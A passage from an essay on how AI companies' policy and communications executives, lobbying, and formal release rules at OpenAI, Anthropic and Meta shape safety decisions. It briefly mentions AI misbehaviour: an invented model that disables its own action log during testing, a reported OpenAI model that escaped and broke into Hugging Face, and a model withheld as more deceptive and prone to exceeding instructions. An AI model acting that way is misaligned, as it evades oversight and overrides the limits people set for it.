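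Airbnb hired Lehane in August 2015, when many cities had laws against turning homes into hotels and many people blamed the company for taking flats off the market. He ran its response like an election campaign. Airbnb's television adverts featured happy middle-class families, according to the Benton Institute's *How a former Bill Clinton aide is rewriting Silicon Valley's political playbook*. The company also encouraged hosts to form "clubs" that it planned to turn into grassroots lobbying groups, according to Business Insider's *Political heavyweights are exiting DC to find a new home*. Airbnb let politicians know that it had almost as many American users as the National Rifle Association had members, and that its polling in six large cities found at least 60% of users would act against a law restricting it, Splinter reported.

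Within 17 months of his arrival at Airbnb, Lehane and his allies had talked more than 100 local governments out of rules that threatened the company's business, according to the Daily Herald's *Airbnb's Chris Lehane rewriting Silicon Valley's political playbook*. When he left for a crypto venture fund, he said this "campaign model" had been the foundation of the company's policy and communications work. Skift's *Airbnb Regulatory Fixer to Depart, Leaving Controversial Legacy* noted that he had often outraged local officials, and that such tactics often get results.

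Asking hosts to defend an income they wanted to keep wasn't sinister, but the tenants who might have gained from stricter rules had nobody comparable to organise them. People who use a chatbot every day could become a constituency like the hosts, while the people who would benefit from preventing an accident don't know who they are.

Lehane set up Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Lapowsky describes how the industry used Fairshake in 2024 to help defeat candidates who had opposed crypto. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Lehane helped to shape, has since brought the method to AI.

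Lehane's admirers don't dispute that he is ruthless. A friend and former colleague told Lapowsky that Lehane takes on a fight only if it matters to him and fits his values. The friend also said OpenAI's importance was a reason to want him there. Jim Steyer, who is Tom Steyer's brother and runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, said Lehane "truly cares about kids and families". OpenAI's spokesperson said Lehane wants the company to be "first to truth" and to offer solutions.

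Most of Lehane's admirers have worked with him. Common Sense Media was also OpenAI's partner on a California ballot measure at the time, though it had earlier called the company's rival proposal a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". But Lapowsky's harshest criticism of OpenAI's policy team comes from one anonymous former employee, and the publisher of her article has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. Both sides agree that Lehane is extremely good at his job but disagree about its purpose.

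### The comparison with tobacco

Critics often compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The comparison is mainly about research. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue that AI companies use methods familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries when they fund university laboratories, sponsor conferences and pay academics who keep their university posts. An industry can influence research this way without asking anyone to lie, by funding only the studies it expects to support its position. Regulators who later look for evidence then find more that favors the industry.

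*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of comments on tobacco rules proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration. In those comments, opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or whose authors had conflicts of interest.

The comparison holds where a company controls the research on its own product. Lapowsky recounts that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, wrote on leaving that its economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI has defended the team's work as rigorous. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the company has the data. In one respect, AI is harder to study independently than smoking was, because scientists need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model but never needed a cigarette maker's permission to study smokers.

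In other respects the comparison with tobacco companies fails. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license companies that build large language models. He has since retreated from that position, but he was publicly asking for controls on his own product, whereas cigarette makers denied that theirs was harmful. The harm from smoking was also visible in hospital records by the time the tobacco companies were disputing it, while many of the worst dangers of AI are forecasts about which independent experts disagree. Someone who doubts these forecasts may be spreading industry propaganda, or may just find them unconvincing.

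Sponsorship does not always silence critics. Birhane and colleagues presented their paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which they list among the events that big technology companies sponsor.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

The optimists' case is stronger if companies hire former officials for their knowledge of government, which may be useful to engineers, than if they hire them for their friends there. Economists have found ways to separate the two motives in the wider lobbying industry, where the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates is known as the revolving door.

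Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, looked at what happens to a lobbyist who used to work for a senator when that senator leaves office. The lobbyist knows exactly as much the day after as the day before, and has only lost a friend in power. The economists used the half-yearly reports that American lobbying firms must file, from 1998 to 2008, and estimated an equation of this form:

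log R = a + bP + controls

Here R is the revenue from the contracts a lobbyist works on, and P is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist once worked for. The term a is a separate constant for each lobbyist that accounts for lasting differences in talent and background, so b measures the value of the connection. The controls include time effects for each party and chamber, because a lobbyist's income may also fall when the whole party loses power.

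A former staffer's lobbying revenue fell by 24% when their senator left, or about $182,000 a year for the typical practice. The drop was immediate, and revenue was still down about 20% three years later. The senator's power also mattered, since lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee lost 36%, while those whose senator had sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations had no measurable loss. The main estimate rests on only 88 lobbyists who lost a senator, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no sign that revenue was falling before the exits, and the result held under several changes to the model.

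In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians to whom they had given campaign money, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists tended to follow. For example, someone who had lobbied on health care would take up defence because a friendly legislator had done so, which would be odd if the lobbyist were selling knowledge of health care.

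The prices point the same way. Other things being equal, a lobbying contract cost 3–5% more if the team included a relevant specialist, and 8–10% more if it included someone with a relevant connection. Experience in the White House carried the largest premium of all, at about 20% for a team consisting entirely of people who had it. (Three of the six executives in the table above have worked there.)

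Still, politicians seem more willing to listen to lobbyists from the opposite party who know the subject. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. This gives the optimists some support, because an expert who can talk to both parties may improve a law.

Neither study covers people quite like Lehane or Cuéllar, because both use revenue figures from outside lobbying firms, and a company's own staff don't bill by the contract. Neither study measures whether clients got the laws they wanted, and a high price for connections doesn't show what clients used them for. The studies still make it hard to believe that companies pay former officials mainly for their expertise.

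Gavin Newsom's term as governor of California ends in January 2027, a year after his former chief of staff, Ann O'Leary, joined OpenAI. If her value to the company lay mostly in knowing Newsom, it should fall soon after he leaves office. If OpenAI relies on her as much under the next governor, her knowledge of how California works was probably more valuable than that connection.

Common Dreams' *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* (2026) argued that hiring relatives of leading Democrats makes it harder for the party to oppose the industry credibly. If that was OpenAI's aim, it had little success in the midterms. By early October, one in five adverts from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres, according to Lehane's own memo.

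### How AI companies influence policy

Research on AI lobbying is newer and relies more on interviews and documents. Much of it concerns regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, asking which channels of influence mattered most. They contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

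| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, but many worried that it would be, mostly through weak rules or none. Their worry contrasts with the popular theory that big AI companies want heavy regulation to crush smaller rivals. Only three of the interviews touched on using policy to affect competition, and one expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

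The experts disagreed about the revolving door, but one predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would have valuable networks and that industry would want to hire them. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had hired Ball after his work on the AI Action Plan, and Anthropic had hired Cuéllar after the study that informed SB 53. Neither document was itself a rule, but the two hires are close to what the expert predicted.

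Seventeen interviews can't show how common each practice is, and these took place before the industry's super PACs became important. At the time, only four of the experts interviewed considered donations and gifts a major channel of influence. Leading the Future, one of those super PACs, raised $125 million in 2025.

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and marked 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and cases of evading or stretching existing law. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it conflicts with the national interest. The researchers consider capture an emergency, but they also write that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs. News articles couldn't provide that measure,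 because journalists can only report the lobbying they find out about.

The best quantitative evidence somewhat favours the companies. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the evidence each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. This conflicts with one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can understand. The finding is consistent with the views of Wei and colleagues' experts, only one of whom mentioned information overload.

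But a company with access to ministers and senators hardly needs citations to influence policy. If 15 of 17 interviews are a guide, the important work happens earlier, when people decide what the argument is about. Lehane's memo, which Politico published the day before the midterms, is an example. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane predicts AI will be the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. He invites candidates to take a "third path" between people who want no speed limits and those who would leave control with "a self-appointed elite". He also warns that a moratorium on data centres could end America's lead over China, and compares support for one to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war.

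The memo does include safety and human control among its five questions for candidates. Lehane presents its poll results in a way that sounds favourable to the industry, but a campaigner for strict regulation could have used the same poll. He reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development and 24% favour a pause. The 66% includes 53% who want stronger safeguards. If both figures are shares of all voters, 77% want either stronger safeguards or a pause, and only 13% want development to continue without stronger safeguards.

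### The same skills for other ends

Defenders of the executives can fairly say that campaigners for strict rules use these methods too. Tom Steyer hired Lehane to work on climate change. Common Sense Media pursued a ballot initiative on child safety before OpenAI did, and people who want tighter AI laws are quick to point out who funds Leading the Future. It would be inconsistent to call revealing an opponent's donors transparency when a non-profit does it and intimidation when a company does. However, industry has far more resources. It hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures Wei and colleagues cite.

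Lobbying can also make the public safer, because good laws need skilled advocates too. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought that some companies sincerely wanted to put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies back rules that write their existing practices into law, so that only their rivals bear the cost. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from a new technology may expose it to regulatory capture instead, because the industry knows much more than its regulators. A company's support for a safety bill is therefore only modest evidence of good intentions, though it is better evidence if the bill would make that company do something expensive that it wasn't already doing.

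The strongest reply to the critics is that skill in persuasion can serve any purpose. Makanju came to OpenAI from Facebook and convinced at least one official that she cared about safety. Lehane has worked for a climate campaigner and for a crypto lobby, and seems to have served both energetically. The critics are right that companies hire such people to win, but what these people fight for depends on their instructions. OpenAI says that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took over policy. If so, a gentler head of global affairs might have softened the company's tone but probably wouldn't have changed its position.

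## The case that formal powers matter more than who is hired

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took over its policy work, and Uber had the same head of communications before and after its reforms. People who hold the third view think such cases are normal, and argue that an executive's character and career matter much less than what the job allows them to do. To prevent a bad release, an executive has to see the evidence, be able to delay the release and take a disagreement to the board, and still have a job afterwards.

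Each of these powers is of little use without the others. An executive can't veto a decision because of a test result they never hear about, and one who sees every result but can't delay anything can only advise. If the executive can reach the board only through the chief executive, the board hears the chief executive's version of the dispute. An executive whom the chief executive can dismiss at will may win one argument but probably won't win a second. Tracey Breeden knew a good deal about assaults on Uber's passengers and argued for candour, but other people decided what Uber published.

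### One defect under three sets of rules

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model on Thursday, a month after a rival's launch. On Monday a tester reports that the model, when asked to repair a server, switched off the log of its own actions in 6 of 200 trials. An engineer thinks the tester set up the trials incorrectly. The tester thinks the behaviour is real and wants six weeks to find the cause. The head of global affairs, a former judge, hears about the report and believes the tester.

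Suppose the head of global affairs, a former judge, reports to the company's president and can only give advice. The former judge writes a clear memo about a defect in a model, and the president passes it on. The chief executive, who has had the power to decide throughout, weighs the memo against the engineer's opinion and the sales forecast, then releases the model. The former judge can resign, or can stay and help draft the company's answer in case the defect becomes public.

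Now suppose that the company's rules forbid any release unless the head of global affairs signs it. They refuse, and Thursday passes without a release. The chief executive can still get it out by the end of the month by appointing somebody more agreeable or changing the rule, but either would take time and the staff would notice. Even with this power, a former judge can't tell whether the engineer is right about the trials, and someone who has to sign every release may soon be signing most of them without reading very far.

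Finally, suppose the tester's report goes straight to a committee that can stop a release and whose members the chief executive can't dismiss. The head of global affairs tells the committee what regulators are likely to ask. The committee hears the tester and the engineer, and orders the six-week delay. It would probably have done the same without hearing from the head of global affairs.

| The executive's position | Who decides | If the executive speaks up | If the executive avoids trouble |
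|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Chief executive | Release on Thursday | Release on Thursday |
| Must sign off | The executive, until the chief executive replaces them or changes the rule | Delay | Release on Thursday |
| Independent committee can stop the release | The committee | Delay | Delay |

The executive's character changes the outcome only when the company needs their sign-off. The third view therefore needs a qualification, because the choice of executive matters a great deal once the post has real power. The choice of committee members matters too.

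A committee with the power to stop releases will also delay some harmless ones. If only one defect report in five is correct, the committee will hold up four harmless releases for every dangerous one. That may still be worthwhile if the dangerous one could do enormous damage.

### Evidence from other industries

There are too few leading AI companies to test the third view statistically, but researchers have studied comparable posts elsewhere. The best study is of chief risk officers, who are supposed to keep a bank's traders and lenders from taking risks that could ruin it. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was a senior executive and one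 of the five best paid, and if their pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking or finance experience.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with each bank's tail risk, measured by how badly its shares did on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better results during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

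This supports the third view, but a cautious culture may lead a bank both to promote its risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans. Using the previous year's score shows that the officer's rank came before the lower risk, but the caution may have come before both. The index also covers people as well as formal powers, since it includes a director's experience. Rank and pay are only rough measures of whether someone can stop a loan.

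The result may apply only partly to AI. Banks learn of many of their bad loans within a few years and can price them, whereas an AI company has few releases to learn from and little data on the worst outcomes. A bank's shareholders also bear much of the loss when it takes a ruinous risk, which gives the board a reason to listen to the risk officer. A serious accident at an AI company would mostly harm people other than its shareholders. The AI executive most like a chief risk officer is also the head of safety, not the head of communications.

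Chief sustainability officers are a closer match for policy executives, because much of their work involves outside critics and they rarely have a veto over products. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief Sustainability Officers and Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a sustainability officer in top management behaved more responsibly and less irresponsibly than those without one, and the difference was larger for irresponsible conduct. The researchers' explanation is that top managers can consider only so many issues at once, and an executive in charge of an issue gets them to consider it.

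If that is right, the third view is too pessimistic, since an executive may be able to prevent some misconduct just by holding the post. But, as at Uber, the appointment may result from reform rather than cause it. The study also mainly compares having the post with not having it, which reveals little about whether officers with more power achieve more. Its findings are also hard to apply to AI, because ordinary corporate misconduct is frequent enough to count from year to year, while the accidents that people worry about most are rare or have never happened.

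The most discouraging evidence comes from employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a study based on a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman (1992) found that many had created equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Edelman argued that these structures demonstrated attention to the law while leaving managers a lot of freedom to carry on as before. Much of the later work on symbolic compliance stems from this study.

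*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a policy or grievance procedure as a sign that the employer had been fair, without asking whether it worked. Employers' own idea of compliance gradually became part of the law as a result.

Neither study measured how much discrimination there was, so they can't show how many of the offices were only symbolic. Published opinions are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because most people who think an employer has treated them unfairly never sue, and many who do sue settle.

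Still, this mechanism may carry over to AI more easily than the banking result does, because AI companies also wrote their own safety rules before legislators acted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes these company frameworks as a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union. A regulator that knows less about the models than the developer does will be tempted to check whether the developer has a review committee, which is easy, rather than whether the committee has ever changed a decision. However, discrimination law has many plaintiffs, who gave the courts thousands of chances to examine whether the policies worked in practice, and courts may get very few such chances with AI safety rules.

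### OpenAI's release rules

OpenAI published its most recent account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees outside research can use the model, and again before its public release. Researchers train models without live internet access. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Another system, the Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

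These powers over models are substantial, but the third view is concerned with whether a reviewer can use them when the chief executive objects. The clearest answer is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Staff test each new frontier model before deployment and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel from several departments. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

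All of these are recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group. In the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's main reviewers are therefore in the first of the three positions in the invented example, though they have far better access to the evidence than the head of global affairs had.

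Above them, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. On paper this is close to the example's third arrangement. But under the framework, the committee requests its information from the company's leadership, and the advisory group doesn't have to tell the committee when the leadership rejects the group's advice. The board may therefore not hear about a decision in time to reverse it, or at all.

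In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a related document from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides.

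Two more recent steps could strengthen the reviewers without giving them a veto. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Under a strict version of this rule, the tester in the example would no longer have to persuade people that a defect was real, because the engineer would have to show that it wasn't.

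In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessment protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outsiders who can see the evidence and publish their findings make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a warning, even if they can't delay anything themselves.

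### Anthropic's release rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one reviewer decision-making power, shared with the chief executive. Under version 3.4, in effect from July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

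The officer's duties include approving release decisions, so this is closer to the second arrangement in the example. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't name anyone who must agree before the company replaces the officer.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. But both bodies must also approve the report when the company relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose it anyway. This check is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument, and it gets easier to make as the race gets worse. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do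 this, OpenAI must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Without such a demand, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

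Anthropic's rules also do more to protect people who disagree. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can report to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, which makes it harder to hide an inconvenient finding.

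| What the reviewer can do | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2025 framework) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (July 2026 policy) |
|---|---|---|
| See the evidence | Yes, for every covered release | Yes |
| Stop a release | No; can only recommend | Shares the decision with the chief executive |
| Reach the board | No guaranteed direct route | Board receives each report after approval |
| Survive a disagreement | Leadership appoints members for one year | No stated protection against dismissal |

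### Where communications and policy executives fit in

Neither company's published rules give a communications or policy executive a formal part in release decisions, though one might still take part in another capacity. OpenAI's framework doesn't list the advisory group's members, so someone from global affairs could be among them, and the chief executive can designate anyone to make the final decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does list who may propose changes to it, including the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and "executive leadership". Lehane or Hazelbaker might count as executive leadership, but proposing a change to the rules is different from deciding on a release.

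The six executives in the earlier table appear only to advise when their companies decide whether to release a model. The lawyers are in a slightly stronger position, because OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The rules do affect these executives' own work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI employees can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements about disclosing it go to the Safety Advisory Group. Communications staff would otherwise have a large say in such disputes, so this moves some of their power to people who understand the incident. It is one of the more promising changes for anyone worried that a skilled press office will keep bad news quiet, although the company's leadership still chooses the group's members.

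If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry and defends a release partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy department's work, including Cuéllar's lobbying, could then appear in a document that justifies the release. This gives the company a reason to press for real rules, but it could also turn lobbying into an excuse. A company can campaign sincerely for a law, fail to get it, and cite the campaign as a reason to continue.

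### When leaders do not want the powers used

One objection is that formal powers work only to the extent that leaders let people use them. A chief executive who dislikes a reviewer's findings can replace the reviewer, cut the reviewer's staff, or persuade the board to change the rules.

Recent events give this objection some support. Monitoring wasn't running on the OpenAI model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. That was a misjudgement, not a refusal, but it shows that a safeguard does nothing if the person who has to switch it on sees no need. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The new system adds about 20% to the computing required, so managers under pressure will have a reason to ask for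 exceptions.

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, the leadership weakened its reviewers without having to overrule them. Even if it was wrong, outsiders had trouble finding out whether an important team existed.

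Anthropic has openly changed a central promise. Its first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI describes. In February 2026 a comprehensive rewrite separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company said it couldn't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the original promise, and anyone who had relied on that promise learned that the company could withdraw it.

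Formal powers can still be useful, even though these cases show that leaders can get around them. A chief executive who ignores an adviser may leave no trace, but removing a required signature takes a step that colleagues and directors can see. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Trust. The company must also publish the new version with a record of what changed, which is how outsiders know the details of the February rewrite. Powers are even harder to get around if the chief executive can't dismiss the people who hold them or rewrite the rules they apply.

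OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests because it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had planned to release it in October and said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that cared only about revenue or its reputation for progress would have been reluctant to say so publicly.

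Under the 2025 framework, nobody below the chief executive could have forced that decision. Whether safety staff persuaded the leadership or it had its own reasons, the outcome depended on what a few people at the top wanted. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for its choice but argued that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Under the framework, the same leaders could have released the model against their safety staff's advice unless the board stepped in.

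## What Meta's record shows

Communications and policy executives at Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, had much more say over the product than the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic give their counterparts. Meta's public policy staff reviewed changes to the news feed and helped decide which posts broke the rules. Meta is therefore the best available test of whether a policy chief with that kind of influence makes a product safer or mostly uses the influence to keep politicians happy. But the policy chiefs may have made little difference. Mark Zuckerberg founded the company, still runs it and controls most of its shareholder votes, so he may have got what he wanted whoever held the job.

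### Schrage and the Definers affair

In 2018 Elliot Schrage ran both communications and policy at Meta. Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House, had built the company's US policy team from scratch, according to *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026).

That November, the New York Times reported that Facebook had hired Definers Public Affairs, a Washington firm that researched its clients' opponents as a political campaign would. Definers had told reporters to look for links between anti-Facebook activists and George Soros, a financier and philanthropist often targeted by anti-Semitic conspiracy theories. Fleishman (2018) reported in *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network's Opponents* that Facebook then ended the relationship.

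Soros had criticised Facebook's "monopolistic" tendencies earlier that year. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, responded by asking staff to find out whether he was shorting the company's stock (betting that its price would fall). Facebook confirmed her request, according to *Facebook Researched George Soros on Sheryl Sandberg's Orders, Says Report* (Meyer, 2018). Investors might have wanted to know the answer, but it couldn't have shown whether Facebook was a monopoly. Lehane's advice to expose critics' interests has the same weakness.

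Schrage took the blame in an internal memo, which Facebook made public the evening before Thanksgiving. He wrote that "Mark and Sheryl relied on me to manage this without controversy" (CNN, *Outgoing Facebook exec takes the fall for targeting George Soros*, 2018). He also said he had approved hiring similar firms (*Outgoing Facebook exec takes fall for hiring opposition firm*, 2018). But Schrage had already announced he was leaving, so he could accept responsibility with little harm to himself or to anyone who was staying.

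News of Sandberg's request came out nine days later. Sandberg denied any part in hiring Definers, and the request doesn't prove otherwise. Still, the affair is a good reason not to rely on a company's own account of who made a decision.

### Writing the rules and lobbying the politicians

Facebook had by then hired Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, to help repair what Fortune (2022) called the company's "combative relationship with policymakers". Kaplan, who stayed on under Clegg as head of global public policy, oversaw the teams that wrote and enforced Facebook's content rules, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists' power*. Staff were objecting to this arrangement by 2019. Their objections became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents to US regulators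 and Congress.

The staff were objecting to the conflict between enforcing Facebook's rules and persuading governments not to regulate the company. Suppose a politician from a country's ruling party posts something that may be hate speech. Someone who only enforces the rules can compare the post with them, but someone who must also persuade that party not to regulate Facebook has a reason to read the rules generously, and may do so without noticing.

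Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, made this argument in 2020, writing that one department was responsible for both the platform's rules and "keeping governments happy". He added that outside the United States, the company generally recruited its local policy heads from the ruling party.

A departing employee collected Stamos's remarks and many similar ones in *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo posted internally in December 2020. The employee wrote that colleagues routinely asked the communications and public policy teams for input on enforcing rules, writing new ones and designing algorithms, and that these teams often blocked changes that could "harm powerful political actors".

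The memo's best-documented example dates from 2019. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Health Feedback, one of Facebook's outside fact-checkers, rated the claim false, and Facebook labelled it. After Republican senators complained, Facebook declared the video ineligible for fact-checking on the basis of a draft policy that, as far as the memo's author knew, it never formally adopted. Facebook also complained to the fact-checkers' network, which upheld the rating but found that Health Feedback should have disclosed its reviewers' links to advocacy groups.

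In early 2020, Facebook's public policy staff challenged several decisions to classify publishers as repeat offenders on misinformation. Most of the challenges were on behalf of large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU, and many succeeded. One staff member warned that a publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had already publicly accused Facebook of bias against conservatives.

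Other cases involved product design or politicians abroad. In July 2020 someone vetoed changes to how Facebook recommended groups, on the grounds that publishers who lost traffic might accuse the company of secretly hiding their posts during the election. Facebook's head of public policy in India opposed a proposal to apply the label "dangerous individual" to a politician who regularly posted hate speech. A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that she had raised concerns about the political fallout but said this wasn't the only reason the politician had stayed on the platform.

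Kaplan also personally pushed for a partnership with the fact-checking arm of the Daily Caller, a right-wing news site, and overruled executives in the Washington office who warned that the site often published misinformation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Popular Information's *The Republican political operatives who call the shots at Facebook*.

Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne denied that the company put profit before safety, and said it had spent $13 billion and had over 40,000 people working to keep users safe. Kaplan said he had "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers, irrespective of ideological viewpoint". Both replies appear in The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*.

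Some of the involvement also had an innocent explanation. Policy staff knew the languages, the local politics and the law, and moderators in California often didn't. The memo's author accepted that this knowledge was useful but thought policy staff could supply it without taking part in moderation decisions. Facebook already enforced its advertising rules this way, and Twitter kept the two departments separate. In September 2020 another employee called for a "firewall" around the moderation teams. Facebook declined to tell reporters what had come of such proposals.

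Leaving a post up isn't always less safe than removing it, which limits what the documents can prove. One colleague replied to the memo that Facebook was already removing too much and infringing free expression. Someone who distrusted the fact-checkers might even see Kaplan as the safeguard. The memo's author was also collecting examples to support an argument, so the memo can't show how often policy staff got their way.

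But the reasons staff gave at the time are the most damaging evidence. In several of these cases, they argued that powerful people would be angry, rather than that the fact-checkers were wrong or the group recommendations were harmless. *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020) quotes a former member of the platform's safety team describing the attitude to Republicans: "Tell them 'yes' or they will hurt us."

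As at Uber, warnings about politics often counted against the safety measure.

### Clegg's request for 45 staff

The strongest evidence for the optimists also comes from Meta. In August 2021 the company's wellbeing team emailed Clegg asking for more staff to work on "currently underinvested" problems, including bullying and compulsive use, according to Silicon Republic. Clegg passed the request to Zuckerberg and backed it. He wrote that the company's wellbeing work was "both understaffed and fragmented", according to a Massachusetts state complaint quoted by Business Insider.

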